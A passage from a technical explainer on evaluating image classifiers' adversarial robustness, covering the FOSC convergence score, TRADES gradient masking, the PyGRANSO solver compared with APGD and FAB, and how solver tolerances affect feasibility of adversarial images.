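FOSC is 0.05, all of it from the second value, which the attack should lower further. The closed form gives the same result. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 3, so the first term is 0.3. The inner product of the perturbation (0.1, −0.05) with the gradient is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05.

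If the attack moves to (0.6, 0.4) and the gradient stays the same, the inner product rises to 0.3 and FOSC falls to 0. The multipliers are 2 for the upper limit of the first value and 1 for the lower limit of the second, so increasing the budget by 0.01 could raise the loss by about 0.03. The gradient norm is the same at both points, so it could not have distinguished them.

Suppose the gradient at (0.6, 0.4) were (−2, −1) instead. Both values would still be at a limit, but lowering the first would raise the loss. The multiplier for its upper limit would have to be −2, which violates the conditions. The first value can fall by 0.2, so FOSC is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Checking whether the perturbation has reached the edge of the budget therefore can't replace computing FOSC.

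### How to read the size of the score

FOSC has the same unit as the loss. With cross-entropy, a loss increase of 0.1 would lower the probability of the true class from 0.50 to about 0.45, if the first-order estimate were exact. The estimate is rarely exact, and it can be too high or too low.

If the loss is concave, meaning that it never rises above its tangents, FOSC is an upper bound on the remaining gain. The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example of a cycle, PGD alternates between 2/255 and 4/255 above the original value, although the best value is at 3.2/255. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the loss falls off with the square of the distance from the best value. FOSC is then ten times the true remaining gain at 2/255 and thirty times at 4/255. It correctly shows that the search is unfinished despite the flat loss curve. But FOSC is higher at 4/255, even though that point is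 better, because it extends the slope all the way to the far limit of the budget.

If the loss is convex, FOSC is instead a lower bound on how much the attack can still gain. In logistic regression, for example, FOSC is 0.18 at the original picture, where p = 0.9, but lowering p to 0.6 raises the cross-entropy by 0.41.

Neural networks are neither concave nor convex overall. Many consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a region where no unit switches on or off, the logits are linear functions of the image and the cross-entropy is convex, so FOSC understates the gain there. The gradient can jump at the boundaries between regions, so FOSC may stay high at a maximum on a boundary. Solvers for non-smooth problems use a different test for this reason.

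In a proof about adversarial training, Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere in the allowed set. Such a loss has only one local maximum, so a search can't get trapped at a worse one. An evaluator can't assume this, because searches do get trapped.

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdAUC* that a much weaker assumption, weak concavity, holds for any loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. Under this assumption, the loss can curve upward by at most some amount γ. The attack can then raise the loss further by at most FOSC plus γ/2 times the squared Euclidean distance from its current image to the farthest allowed one. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that squared distance can reach 12. Even γ = 1 would then add 6 to the bound, enough to take the probability of the true class from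 nearly 1 to about 0.002. A low FOSC therefore gives almost no guarantee about distant parts of the allowed set.

The score also changes with the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten changes neither its maxima nor the path of PGD with sign steps, but it multiplies FOSC by ten. A threshold that suits one model or loss may be useless for another. Dividing by ε‖g‖₁ removes the scale:

normalised FOSC = FOSC / (ε‖g‖₁).

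If the pixel range doesn't restrict the perturbation, the normalised score is 1 at the original picture, 0 at a stationary point with a non-zero gradient, and 2 if every pixel value is at the wrong limit. In the worked example, it is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, at (0.6, 0.45). It is undefined (0/0) when the gradient is zero, and unreliable when the gradient is so small that rounding errors dominate it. With a zero gradient, the unnormalised score is 0, so a model whose gradients vanish passes the test even at the original picture. It makes sense to record the gradient's norm next to both scores.

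### Which inputs need the test

In the max-loss form, stationarity matters only for inputs on which the attack has failed. Once the attack has found a valid adversarial example, it doesn't matter whether another has a higher loss. An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds will often leave a high FOSC on its successes, and including them in an average would make an adequate attack look unfinished.

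In the running example of 1,000 images, 600 survive the attack, and the evaluator needs one stationarity score for each. The evaluator must compute the score at the perturbed image with the highest loss found, which may not be the last one, using the same loss that the attack maximized. PGD already computes a gradient at every step, so the test needs at most 600 extra gradients, one per surviving image, compared with the 60,000 that the 100-iteration attack computed on those images.

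A high score means the attack could still increase the loss on that image, but not that an adversarial example exists. Many of the 500 truly robust images in the example may have high scores, because the attack can stop before the maximum on a robust image too. A high score is a reason to continue the run with smaller steps and see whether the attack succeeds or the score falls. A low score means more steps from the same point are unlikely to help, although a new starting point or a different loss still might.

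FOSC is easier to interpret with the margin loss, which has to rise above zero for the attack to succeed. Suppose FOSC is 0.05 on two surviving images, and the margin loss is −0.02 on one and −3 on the other. To first order, the loss could still rise by up to 0.05, which is enough to change the prediction on the first image but far too little on the second. Curvature can make this estimate wrong, but it is a reasonable way to decide which surviving images to spend more computation on first.

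### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues developed FOSC for adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs every batch of training images and the network learns from the perturbed images. They wanted to know how well the attack solves its optimisation problem at different stages of training.

They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, with a budget of ε = 8/255 and steps of ε/4. They then attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, the network's accuracy fell and its mean loss rose, both roughly linearly. Gradient size alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because cross-entropy gradients are usually larger on misclassified images. But the groups contain different images, so the result doesn't show how much lowering FOSC on a given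 image would increase the attack's chance of success.

A second measurement tracked FOSC and the loss at each step on 20 randomly chosen images. FOSC fell consistently towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. FOSC is therefore a more practical sign of convergence than the loss, because its target is zero for every image, while the maximum loss on a particular image is not known in advance.

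FOSC values also differed between training step sizes, even though the loss distributions were almost identical. With 20 steps per attack, networks trained with step sizes of ε/2 or ε/4 were the most robust, and their training examples had FOSC values closest to zero. With a step size of ε/6, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference to either robustness or FOSC. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole allowed range in a straight line.

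Even so, ten-step PGD often stopped short of a stationary point late in standard training, when less than 30% of the training examples had a FOSC between 0 and 0.1. The scores were much lower early in training, so the attack was coming closer to a stationary point then. Wang and colleagues suspected that such strong adversarial examples harmed the network so early. They replaced PGD with the single-step attack FGSM for the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and the final robustness improved.

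This led them to a method that controls the score directly. PGD stops on each training image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases steadily to zero by epoch 100 of 120. At epoch 50, for example, the threshold is 0.25. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, where C&W is a 30-step PGD attack on a loss devised by Carlini and Wagner:

| Network and training | No attack | 20-step PGD | C&W |
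|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard adversarial training | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer, FOSC threshold | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, FOSC threshold | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gains are 2.4 and 2.9 percentage points under PGD, the kind of attack used in training, but only 0.9 and 0.5 under C&W. Wang and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed and tested no attack stronger than these two, so it is uncertain whether the gains would hold under one. The FOSC measurements are less affected by this problem, because they describe how close PGD came to a stationary point, which does not depend on whether a stronger attack would have succeeded.

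Hou and colleagues have since used the score to control attack strength when training on datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, and *DAC-LoRA* (2025) used it in the same way when adapting a pretrained model with only a few examples per class.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES training

TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training. Its objective has one term for accuracy on original images and another, weighted by a parameter β, for the difference between the model's outputs on an original image and on an altered version of it. During training, PGD searches for the altered version that makes this difference largest.

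*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares the accuracy of networks trained with TRADES under various settings when attacked with PGD on validation images and with AutoAttack on test images. Accuracy is normally somewhat higher under PGD because it is the weaker attack, but in some runs it was disproportionately high, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

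The problem is hard to predict because it appears in only some runs. It was more likely with small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10.

To find the cause, the study examined FOSC, how well the inner attack maximised its objective, and gradient information. It also uses FOSC as a warning sign, and recommends adding Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC exceeds a chosen threshold. This implies that accuracy under PGD can be high even when there is evidence that PGD has not solved its optimisation problem.

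The study attributes the overestimation to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are absent, tiny or misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. If so, PGD accuracy is high in the unstable runs because the gradients no longer lead PGD to adversarial examples that AutoAttack can still find. In some of these runs the overestimation later disappeared, so the masking need not be permanent.

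A high FOSC alone could not have established gradient masking, because it would also appear if the loss surface were smooth and the attack took too few steps. Continuing PGD on the surviving images would help to distinguish these cases. On a smooth surface, the score should fall steadily as long as the steps are small enough, but if the gradient changes direction at every step, the score may stay high however long the attack runs. In the TRADES study, it was the comparison with AutoAttack that showed how much PGD had overstated robustness.

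*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an open-source testing tool, routinely computes FOSC and a second measure, based on how well the network separates the classes internally, before it runs computationally heavy attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations that the combined check flagged did have gradient masking. That figure does not separate the contribution of FOSC from that of the other measure, or show how many masked models the check missed. For an evaluator, those misses are the more dangerous errors, since a model with vanishing gradients has a FOSC close to zero.

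## A solver that stops on stationarity and feasibility tolerances

FOSC can show that a PGD run is unfinished, but it becomes unreliable where the gradient jumps. PGD also works only with distances that have a known projection. Liang and colleagues avoid both problems with PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver that needs no projection and normally stops when its result is nearly stationary and nearly feasible.

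### Distances without a projection

PGD's projection is exact under an ℓ∞ budget. The usual two-step projection for an ℓ2 budget combined with the pixel range gives an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one.

A perceptual distance is much harder for PGD to handle. It is the distance between two pictures' internal features in a neural network. The pictures within a given perceptual distance of the original form a complicated, non-convex set, and no formula gives the nearest picture in that set, so PGD would have to solve another hard problem at every step.

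The min-radius form has this difficulty even with ordinary distances, because its feasible set consists of misclassified images. Under the ℓ2 norm, projecting the original image onto that set is the same as solving the problem.

General constrained solvers take the objective and the constraints as functions and don't use projections. However, many of them, including Knitro and IPOPT, assume that these functions have continuous gradients, which the ℓ∞ distance and ReLU networks don't have. PyGRANSO only requires gradients to exist almost everywhere.

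### Gradients near a kink

The function |x| has its minimum at 0. Its gradient is −1 at every negative x and +1 at every positive x, so the gradient's magnitude is the same at 0.001 as at 1,000. A test that requires a small gradient will therefore never pass, however close the search comes to the minimum.

For non-smooth functions, a point counts as stationary if some weighted average of the gradients in its immediate surroundings is zero. Two gradients from opposite sides of 0 are therefore enough to show that 0 is stationary here. The slopes are −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so weights of one half each give an average of 0. If the slopes were −1 and +3, weights of three quarters and one quarter would also give 0.

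The points must be close together, because the gradients of x² at −5 and +5 also average to zero even though neither point is near the minimum. As with smooth functions, stationary points include maxima. For example, the gradients of −|x| on either side of 0 average to zero.

Curtis and Overton (2009), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization*, sample gradients at random points near the current one. They prove their method converges to stationary points with probability one. But the number of gradients it needs per step grows in proportion to the number of variables, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

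*A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization* (Curtis, Mitchell and Overton, 2016) avoids this extra computation by reusing gradients from recent steps. Its MATLAB package, GRANSO, required users to derive and program every gradient by hand, which is impractical for a deep network. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) describes PyGRANSO, a version for the machine-learning library PyTorch that computes gradients automatically and runs on graphics processors.

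### One function for the loss and the constraints

PyGRANSO minimises an objective F(x′) subject to constraints of the form cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0. In the max-loss form, F is the negative of the loss and the budget becomes d(x, x′) − ε ≤ 0. In the min-radius form, F is the distance and one of the constraints demands misclassification. The solver combines everything in a penalty function:

φ(x′) = w·F(x′) + v(x′), where v(x′) = Σᵢ max(cᵢ(x′), 0).

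Here v is the total constraint violation, and the positive weight w sets how much the objective counts against it.

If a perturbation is a single number δ with a budget of 1 and the loss is 3δ, the allowed perturbation with the highest loss is δ = 1. The penalty function is −3wδ + max(δ − 1, 0), which has slope −3w inside the budget and 1 − 3w outside it. With w = 0.2, the slopes are −0.6 and +0.4, so the minimum is at δ = 1. With w = 0.5, they are −1.5 and −0.5, so the function falls without limit as δ grows. Any positive w below one third works here, but the threshold depends on how steep the loss is at the solution, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance.

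The penalty function has a kink at δ = 1, even though the loss and the constraint are straight lines. An attack that ends at the edge of its budget therefore usually ends at a kink, even if the network is smooth.

### How the solver takes a step

Each iteration has three parts.

1. **The quadratic subproblem.** The solver replaces F and the constraints with their tangents at the current point, adds a curvature term, and finds the step d that solves

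   minimise w(F + ∇F·d) + Σᵢ sᵢ + ½ dᵀHd over d and s, subject to cᵢ + ∇cᵢ·d ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

Each sᵢ is the violation of constraint i that the tangents predict after the step. The matrix H approximates the curvature of φ. The standard BFGS method builds H from changes in the gradient between steps.

2. **Steering.** If the step promises too little progress towards feasibility, the solver computes a second step with w = 0, which ignores the loss. This gives an estimate of the most progress it could make. It then lowers w and solves the subproblem again until the predicted progress is a sufficient fraction of that amount. In their experiments, Curtis and colleagues set the fraction to a tenth and lowered w by 10% at a time, at most ten times per iteration.

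3. **The line search.** The solver tries different lengths along the chosen direction. It accepts one only if φ falls by enough and the downhill slope has flattened by enough, which rules out very short steps. PGD, by contrast, takes its step whether or not the loss rises.

Suppose that in the one-value example the search is at δ = 2, with w = 0.5 and H = 1. The violation is 1, and the subproblem gives a step of +0.5, which moves δ further from the allowed set. With w = 0, the step would be −1 and would remove the whole violation, so the solver requires a predicted reduction in violation of at least 0.1. Five cuts lower w to about 0.295, which gives a step of about −0.11. Since w is now below one third, the minimum of φ is at the constrained solution.

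Without steering, the evaluator has to guess w, run the search to the end and, if the result is infeasible, lower w and start again. But steering can only lower w, which is a problem when the objective is already small compared with the violation.

### When the solver stops

To estimate stationarity, PyGRANSO takes the gradients of F and of the constraints at recent points that lie close together. It then solves a second quadratic problem to find the weighted combination of these gradients closest to zero. The weights on the gradients of F add up to w, and the weights λ on the constraint gradients lie between 0 and 1. The problem also penalizes weight on constraints that are satisfied with a margin. PyGRANSO multiplies the combination by the inverse of H to get a step, and the length of that step is the stationarity estimate.

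With w = 0.2 and H = 1 in the example, the weighted gradient of F is −0.6. At δ = 1, the constraint gradient of 1 is multiplied by λ = 0.6, which cancels the weighted gradient, so the estimate is 0. At δ = 0.5, the constraint is slack and λ is only 0.1, so the estimate is 0.5, which in this case equals the remaining distance to the edge. FOSC at the same point would be 1.5, because it measures the predicted gain in loss (3 × 0.5) instead of the length of a step.

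The solver stops successfully when the stationarity estimate and the total violation v are both below their tolerances. These two tests are a numerical version of the KKT conditions. When the estimate is zero, w∇F + Σᵢ λᵢ∇cᵢ = 0, with averages of nearby gradients replacing single gradients at a kink. Dividing by w gives the usual stationarity condition with multipliers λᵢ/w. In the example, the multiplier is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which is the rate at which the best loss would rise with the budget. The weights are non-negative by construction, discouraging weight on slack constraints approximates complementary slackness, and the test on v checks feasibility.

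Neither test is enough on its own. Suppose the loss is −(δ − 2)², which peaks outside the budget of 1, and w = 1. The penalty function then has its minimum at δ = 1.5, where the stationarity estimate is zero but the perturbation is 50% over budget. The feasibility test alone is even easier to pass in the max-loss form, since the unaltered picture is always feasible.

Other constrained solvers also require both stationarity and feasibility. According to the *Termination criteria* page of Artelys' Knitro documentation, Knitro treats a solution as optimal only if it is feasible and meets the optimality conditions within tolerance. Knitro applies these conditions after any internal rescaling of the problem, so the same tolerance can be stricter or looser in the original units.

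PyGRANSO's estimate has a related weakness because it depends on w. If steering had lowered w to 0.002 in the first example while H was still 1, the estimate at δ = 0.5 would be 0.006. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver would stop with half the budget unused and the loss still rising steeply. Later updates of H can compensate for a small w, but a low estimate is more convincing if the evaluator also reports w and the gradient of the loss.

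A run can also stop because the line search finds no acceptable step. This can happen well before the iteration limit, with neither tolerance met, so an early stop doesn't prove convergence. An evaluator needs to record why each run stopped as well as when.

Curtis and colleagues state that their algorithm has no convergence guarantee. They tested it on 200 problems from the design of control systems, many with kinks at the solution. On one problem with 26 variables, it found a much better solution than the gradient-sampling method, which does have a convergence proof, and took far less time. These results are encouraging, but an image classifier involves thousands of variables and a very different objective.

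### Adapting the solver to images

Liang and colleagues found that PyGRANSO was slow and often gave poor results when they applied it to attacks without modification, so they made five changes.

The first is constraint folding, which replaces a group of constraints with a single constraint on the Euclidean length of their violations. This helps because the quadratic subproblems become harder as constraints are added, and the pixel range alone gives a CIFAR-10 image 6,144 constraints, two for each value. If the allowed range is 0 to 1 and three pixel values are 1.03, 0.50 and −0.04, the violations are 0.03, 0 and 0.04, and the folded violation is 0.05. The folded violation is zero exactly when every value is in range, so the allowed set stays the same.

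PyGRANSO can handle the kink that folding adds, but folding also makes the violation and its gradient zero throughout the allowed set, so the solver can't detect a nearby edge until a step crosses it. If the loss is still rising at the edge, gradients from inside the set can't cancel its slope, so the stationarity estimate can fall to zero there only if the recent points include some just outside.

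The second change concerns the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is non-zero only for the value or values with the largest change, often just one of 3,072, so a correction may move only a few pixels at a time. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and three values have changed by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The gradient of the norm is (1, 0, 0). Liang and colleagues limit each value separately and combine the limits into a single constraint. The violations are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the gradient of the combined constraint is about (0.89, 0.45, 0), which corrects both values that exceed the budget at once.

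*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary version of the work, tested three variants of the ℓ∞ attack on one CIFAR-10 image, with a limit of 600 seconds each. Only the variant with both the rewritten constraint and folding finished in time.

In the min-radius form, the rewritten ℓ∞ problem minimises an extra variable t and requires every pixel change to be at most t. The rewritten ℓ1 problem gives each pixel value its own tᵢ and minimises the sum of the tᵢ. It led to a much smaller radius than the original ℓ1 problem on all but one of 18 CIFAR-10 images.

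The third change is to rescale the objective. Under ℓ∞, t is typically around 0.01, whereas the folded violation combines thousands of values and can be far larger. Steering can only reduce the objective's weight further, so the solver works on feasibility and hardly reduces t. Liang and colleagues therefore minimise t√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this turns 0.03 into about 1.7. In their example without rescaling, the line search failed after about 25 iterations and left a much larger radius, even though they had set both tolerances to 10⁻⁸.

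The fourth change, loss clipping, deals with the opposite imbalance in the max-loss form. Cross-entropy and the margin loss can grow without limit outside the budget, so the solver may keep raising the loss while making little progress towards feasibility. Liang and colleagues cap the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value means success. They cap cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. Above that value, the true class has less than an equal share of the probability, so another class must have a higher probability.

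Clipping makes the loss flat above the cap, so its gradient there is zero and any feasible picture passes the stationarity test. This is harmless when the attack has succeeded, and it saves computation. The test remains informative for inputs that survive the attack, because their loss has usually not reached the cap.

Finally, the solver runs in two stages to reduce the risk of ending at a poor local solution. The first stage runs a small number of iterations from each of ten random points. It then selects the feasible result with the best objective or, if none is feasible, the result with the smallest violation. The second stage restarts from the random point that produced this result and continues until the solver stops. The other nine runs never reach convergence, so the final stationarity estimate gives no information about what they might have found.

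### Settings and unfinished runs

Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01. For the max-loss form, they ran a first stage of 20 iterations and limited the second to 400. For the min-radius form, they ran a first stage of 50 iterations and limited the second to 4,000. For their main comparisons, they lengthened the first stage to 40 iterations in the max-loss form. For the min-radius form on ImageNet-100, they used a first stage of 200 iterations and a limit of 5,000.

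The solver stopped at different iterations for different images, as shown by histograms for 88 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet-100 images. A run that ends at the iteration limit has not met both tolerances. The end of an APGD run does not indicate whether the tolerances were met.

An evaluator can use the final stationarity estimate, violation and objective of such a run to decide whether to continue it. Liang and colleagues recommend this but do not report what happened when they continued runs. Their histograms therefore show which searches were unfinished, but not how many surviving images would no longer count as robust after a longer search. A histogram of stopping times also cannot distinguish runs that met the tolerances from runs in which the line search failed.

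### Robust accuracy compared with APGD

Liang and colleagues attacked publicly available models with both solvers and both losses. The last column counts an image as robust only if all four attacks failed:

| Data and budget | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | PyGRANSO, margin | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 73.29% | 0.97% | 0.00% | 17.93% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
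| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 81.81% | 81.06% | 81.99% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 69.44% | 67.71% | 88.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 42.44% | 44.06% | 42.50% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 46.78% | 47.54% | 73.92% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

With the margin loss, PyGRANSO and APGD are within about half a percentage point of each other in every row. PyGRANSO is slightly ahead under ℓ2, and APGD is slightly ahead under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

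Pooling the attacks gives the lowest figure in every row, though APGD alone matches it under ℓ1. Liang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation with too narrow a set of attacks will overstate robustness. But most of the gain comes from using two losses. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, APGD with both losses gives 67.33%, and adding PyGRANSO lowers the figure by only 0.07 points. PyGRANSO's largest contribution is on ImageNet-100 under ℓ2, where it lowers the figure from 40.86% to 40.46%. For the common norms, the solver is a useful additional attack, but it finds only a few adversarial examples that APGD misses.

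### When the solver itself overstates robustness

PyGRANSO's results are much worse with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, PyGRANSO reduced accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 90.81% to 88.71%, while APGD reduced it by 21.4 points with the same loss. On ImageNet-100 under ℓ∞, PyGRANSO reduced accuracy by 1.1 points and APGD by 28.3. An evaluator who relied on PyGRANSO with cross-entropy would have reported that the attack barely affected either model.

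Liang and colleagues suggest that poor scaling is the likely cause. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the constraint violation stays on the same scale or shrinks, so the objective can dominate the search. The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the margin always has size 1. But loss scaling can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy worked well under ℓ2 on both datasets. The problem seems to depend on how the loss interacts with the particular constraint.

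The results are sensitive to the set-up. The preliminary 2022 version capped cross-entropy at 10 instead of 2.3 and reported 73.6% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, about 15 points lower than the later version. With the margin loss, it reported 72.8%, 4.6 points higher than the later version. The preliminary version also differed in other ways, such as clipping values inside the model to enforce the pixel range, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped or harmed each attack.

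Liang and colleagues do not report the stationarity estimates, violations or stopping reasons for these runs, so their results don't show whether the stopping tests detected the failures. If most of the failed runs ended outside the budget or at the iteration limit, the tests would have detected them. That pattern would fit the scaling explanation, in which the search has trouble reaching feasibility. If steering instead made w very small, some runs could have met both tolerances at weak perturbations, and an evaluator relying on the tests would have been falsely reassured.

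Either way, having a principled stopping rule did not make the attack strong. APGD, which has no convergence test, found far more adversarial examples with the same loss. Comparing attacks or losses can also catch such a failure when the tests miss it, since 88.71% is implausible once another attack, or the same solver with a different loss, gives 68%.

### Radii compared with FAB

In the min-radius form, the better attack is the one that finds the smaller radius. Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images and a similar number from ImageNet-100. A negative difference means that PyGRANSO found the smaller radius:

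| Data and distance | FAB, mean radius | PyGRANSO, mean radius | Mean difference | Standard deviation of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | −1.89 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.019 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | −27.31 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | −0.042 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

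The published figures for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ are inconsistent, since two equal means can't differ by 0.0008, but any difference there is small.

PyGRANSO has a clear advantage under ℓ1, where its mean radius is about 14% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 6% smaller on ImageNet-100. Liang and colleagues also describe it as better on average under ℓ2, but the evidence is weak. On CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 0.250 over 88 images gives the mean difference a standard error of about 0.027, which is larger than the difference. The standard error is also larger than the difference on ImageNet-100.

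The standard deviations also show that the two solvers often find different radii for the same image. An evaluator can run both and keep the smaller valid radius for each image. This can only tighten the upper bound, and it can change whether an image counts as robust at a given budget even when the solvers' average radii are almost equal.

### Running time and independent evidence

In the max-loss form, PyGRANSO took about ten times as long as APGD with AutoAttack's default five restarts of 100 iterations each. In the min-radius form, it was faster than FAB on average, except on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. These times were measured with tolerances of 0.01 on one type of GPU, and stricter tolerances would take longer.

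Liang and colleagues recommend the solver for evaluations in which reliability matters more than speed, and do not consider it practical for adversarial training. To save time, an evaluator can run APGD first and use PyGRANSO only on the images for which APGD found no adversarial example, which in the running example means 600 images instead of 900. The solver is most useful for distances that PGD can't handle, such as a perceptual distance, because evaluating them would otherwise require a purpose-built attack.

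Almost all the evidence on PyGRANSO as an attack comes from its developers, and few or no independent robustness evaluations appear to have used or criticised it since 2023. In another field, *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025), a mathematics paper on dynamical systems, describes the algorithm as more efficient than gradient sampling, which needs too many gradients for the paper's main problem. The software is still maintained but has a small following. The *PyGRANSO* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 42 stars, six forks and a last code update in October 2025. Until other groups test the solver on more models, the cross-entropy failure is a good reason to use it alongside established attacks and to report why each run stopped.

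## Testing feasibility and choosing tolerances

PyGRANSO accepts a result once its total constraint violation falls below a tolerance, so the image it returns can lie slightly outside the perturbation budget. Liang and colleagues point out that penalty attacks do not guarantee a feasible result, so their images can also exceed the budget. An evaluator who uses such an attack must decide how to treat images that fool the model but exceed the budget.

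### Counting or discarding over-budget images

Counting an over-budget image as a success makes the model look less robust than it is, the opposite of the error caused by a failed attack. A larger change is more likely to fool the model, and may do so even when no adversarial example exists within ε. Discarding the image restores the upper bound on robust accuracy, but it also counts the input as a survivor, even though a valid adversarial example may lie just inside the budget.

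In the running example, 600 of the 1,000 images survive the attack, but 100 of these are vulnerable. Suppose that for 150 of the 600, the attack returned an over-budget image that fools the model, and that 90 of these 150 inputs are vulnerable and 60 are robust. Counting all 150 as successful attacks gives a robust accuracy of 45%, below the true 50%. Discarding the over-budget images gives 60%. If the evaluator instead continues the search from those images within the exact budget and finds valid examples for the 90 vulnerable inputs, robust accuracy is 51%.

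Over-budget images can be good places to start such a search. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses them deliberately in an attack for ℓ1 budgets. The attack runs the first 30% of its iterations within a budget of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε, and projects its result onto the smaller set each time the budget shrinks. The points with the highest loss usually lie on the edge of the final set, where they can take many steps to find, but they are in the interior of the larger sets. In a run of 100 iterations, only images from iteration 60 onward can count as successes.

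### Stationary or not, feasible or not

In the max-loss form, the stationarity and feasibility tests together call for the following actions:

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Stationary** | Count a success if the model errs. Otherwise the input survives, and a new starting point or loss is more promising than more steps. | Do not count it. Give the constraints more weight, or restart from a feasible point. |
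| **Not stationary** | Count a success if the model errs. Otherwise continue the run before calling the input a survivor. | Do not count it. Continue the run, or restart if the violation has stopped falling. |

A result that is stationary but infeasible can have two causes. The loss may outweigh the constraints in the solver's penalty function, as in the earlier example that settled at one and a half times the budget. Lowering the weight on the loss solves this. The search may also have reached a point where no small move reduces the violation, which Madabhushi and colleagues call an infeasible stationary point. This can't happen with an ordinary norm budget and the pixel range, because together they form a convex set, and moving straight toward that set always reduces the violation. It can happen with a perceptual distance or a misclassification constraint, and then the search needs a new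 starting point.

Keeping the tests separate helps because each failure needs a different correction. For example, Madabhushi and colleagues build on a solver that halves one parameter when its feasibility test fails and another when its complementary slackness test fails.

In the min-radius form, stationarity matters even for successful attacks, because an unfinished search can return a radius that is much larger than necessary.

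### What a tolerance of 0.01 allows

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PyGRANSO's tolerance of 0.01 applies to the folded violation, which is the Euclidean length of the vector of amounts by which pixel values exceed the budget. With ε = 0.03, one pixel value may therefore exceed the budget by 0.01, a third of ε, if every other value stays within it. Six values could each exceed it by 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image exceed it equally, each can do so by only 0.01/√3072, or about 0.00018.

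Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the same tolerance allows an excess of only 2%. For the ImageNet-100 budgets that Liang and colleagues used, it allows an excess of 0.2% under ℓ2 but 63% on a single pixel value under ℓ∞. These are maximums, because the tolerance covers the budget and the pixel range together.

To first order, a folded violation of 0.01 can increase the loss by at most 0.01‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss. If the gradient of the margin loss has a Euclidean norm of 5, the increase can reach 0.05, so an attack that uses the tolerance could cause an image whose margin loss is −0.03 within the exact budget to be misclassified.

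*Tolerances and user scaling*, a manual page for the commercial solver Gurobi, describes the tolerance as creating a gray zone of slightly infeasible solutions that the solver accepts but does not explicitly look for. An attack may often end up in this zone. In some of the example runs that Liang and colleagues plot, the search stops when the violation drops below 0.01, so a search that approaches the allowed set from outside can stop while still over budget.

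Another solver can apply the same tolerance differently. AIMMS's *Constraint violation tolerance* gives a default of 0.0001 for the solver IPOPT, which applies it to the largest single violation. AIMMS's *Acceptable Constraint Violation Tolerance* describes a looser level of 0.01. If each pixel value had its own limit, that looser level would let all 3,072 values exceed the budget by 0.01 at once, for a folded violation of about 0.55.

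To compare results from different solvers, an evaluator has to measure every constraint violation in the same units, preferably those of the original problem. SAS's *Solver Termination Criterion* describes a solver whose stopping test checks optimality on an internally rescaled problem but measures constraint violation on the original one, because that is usually the violation the user cares about.

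### Misclassification within a tolerance

In the min-radius form, the violation of the misclassification constraint is the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the highest other logit. If these logits are 4.205 and 4.200, the violation is 0.005. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts this image as feasible, but the model still classifies it correctly.

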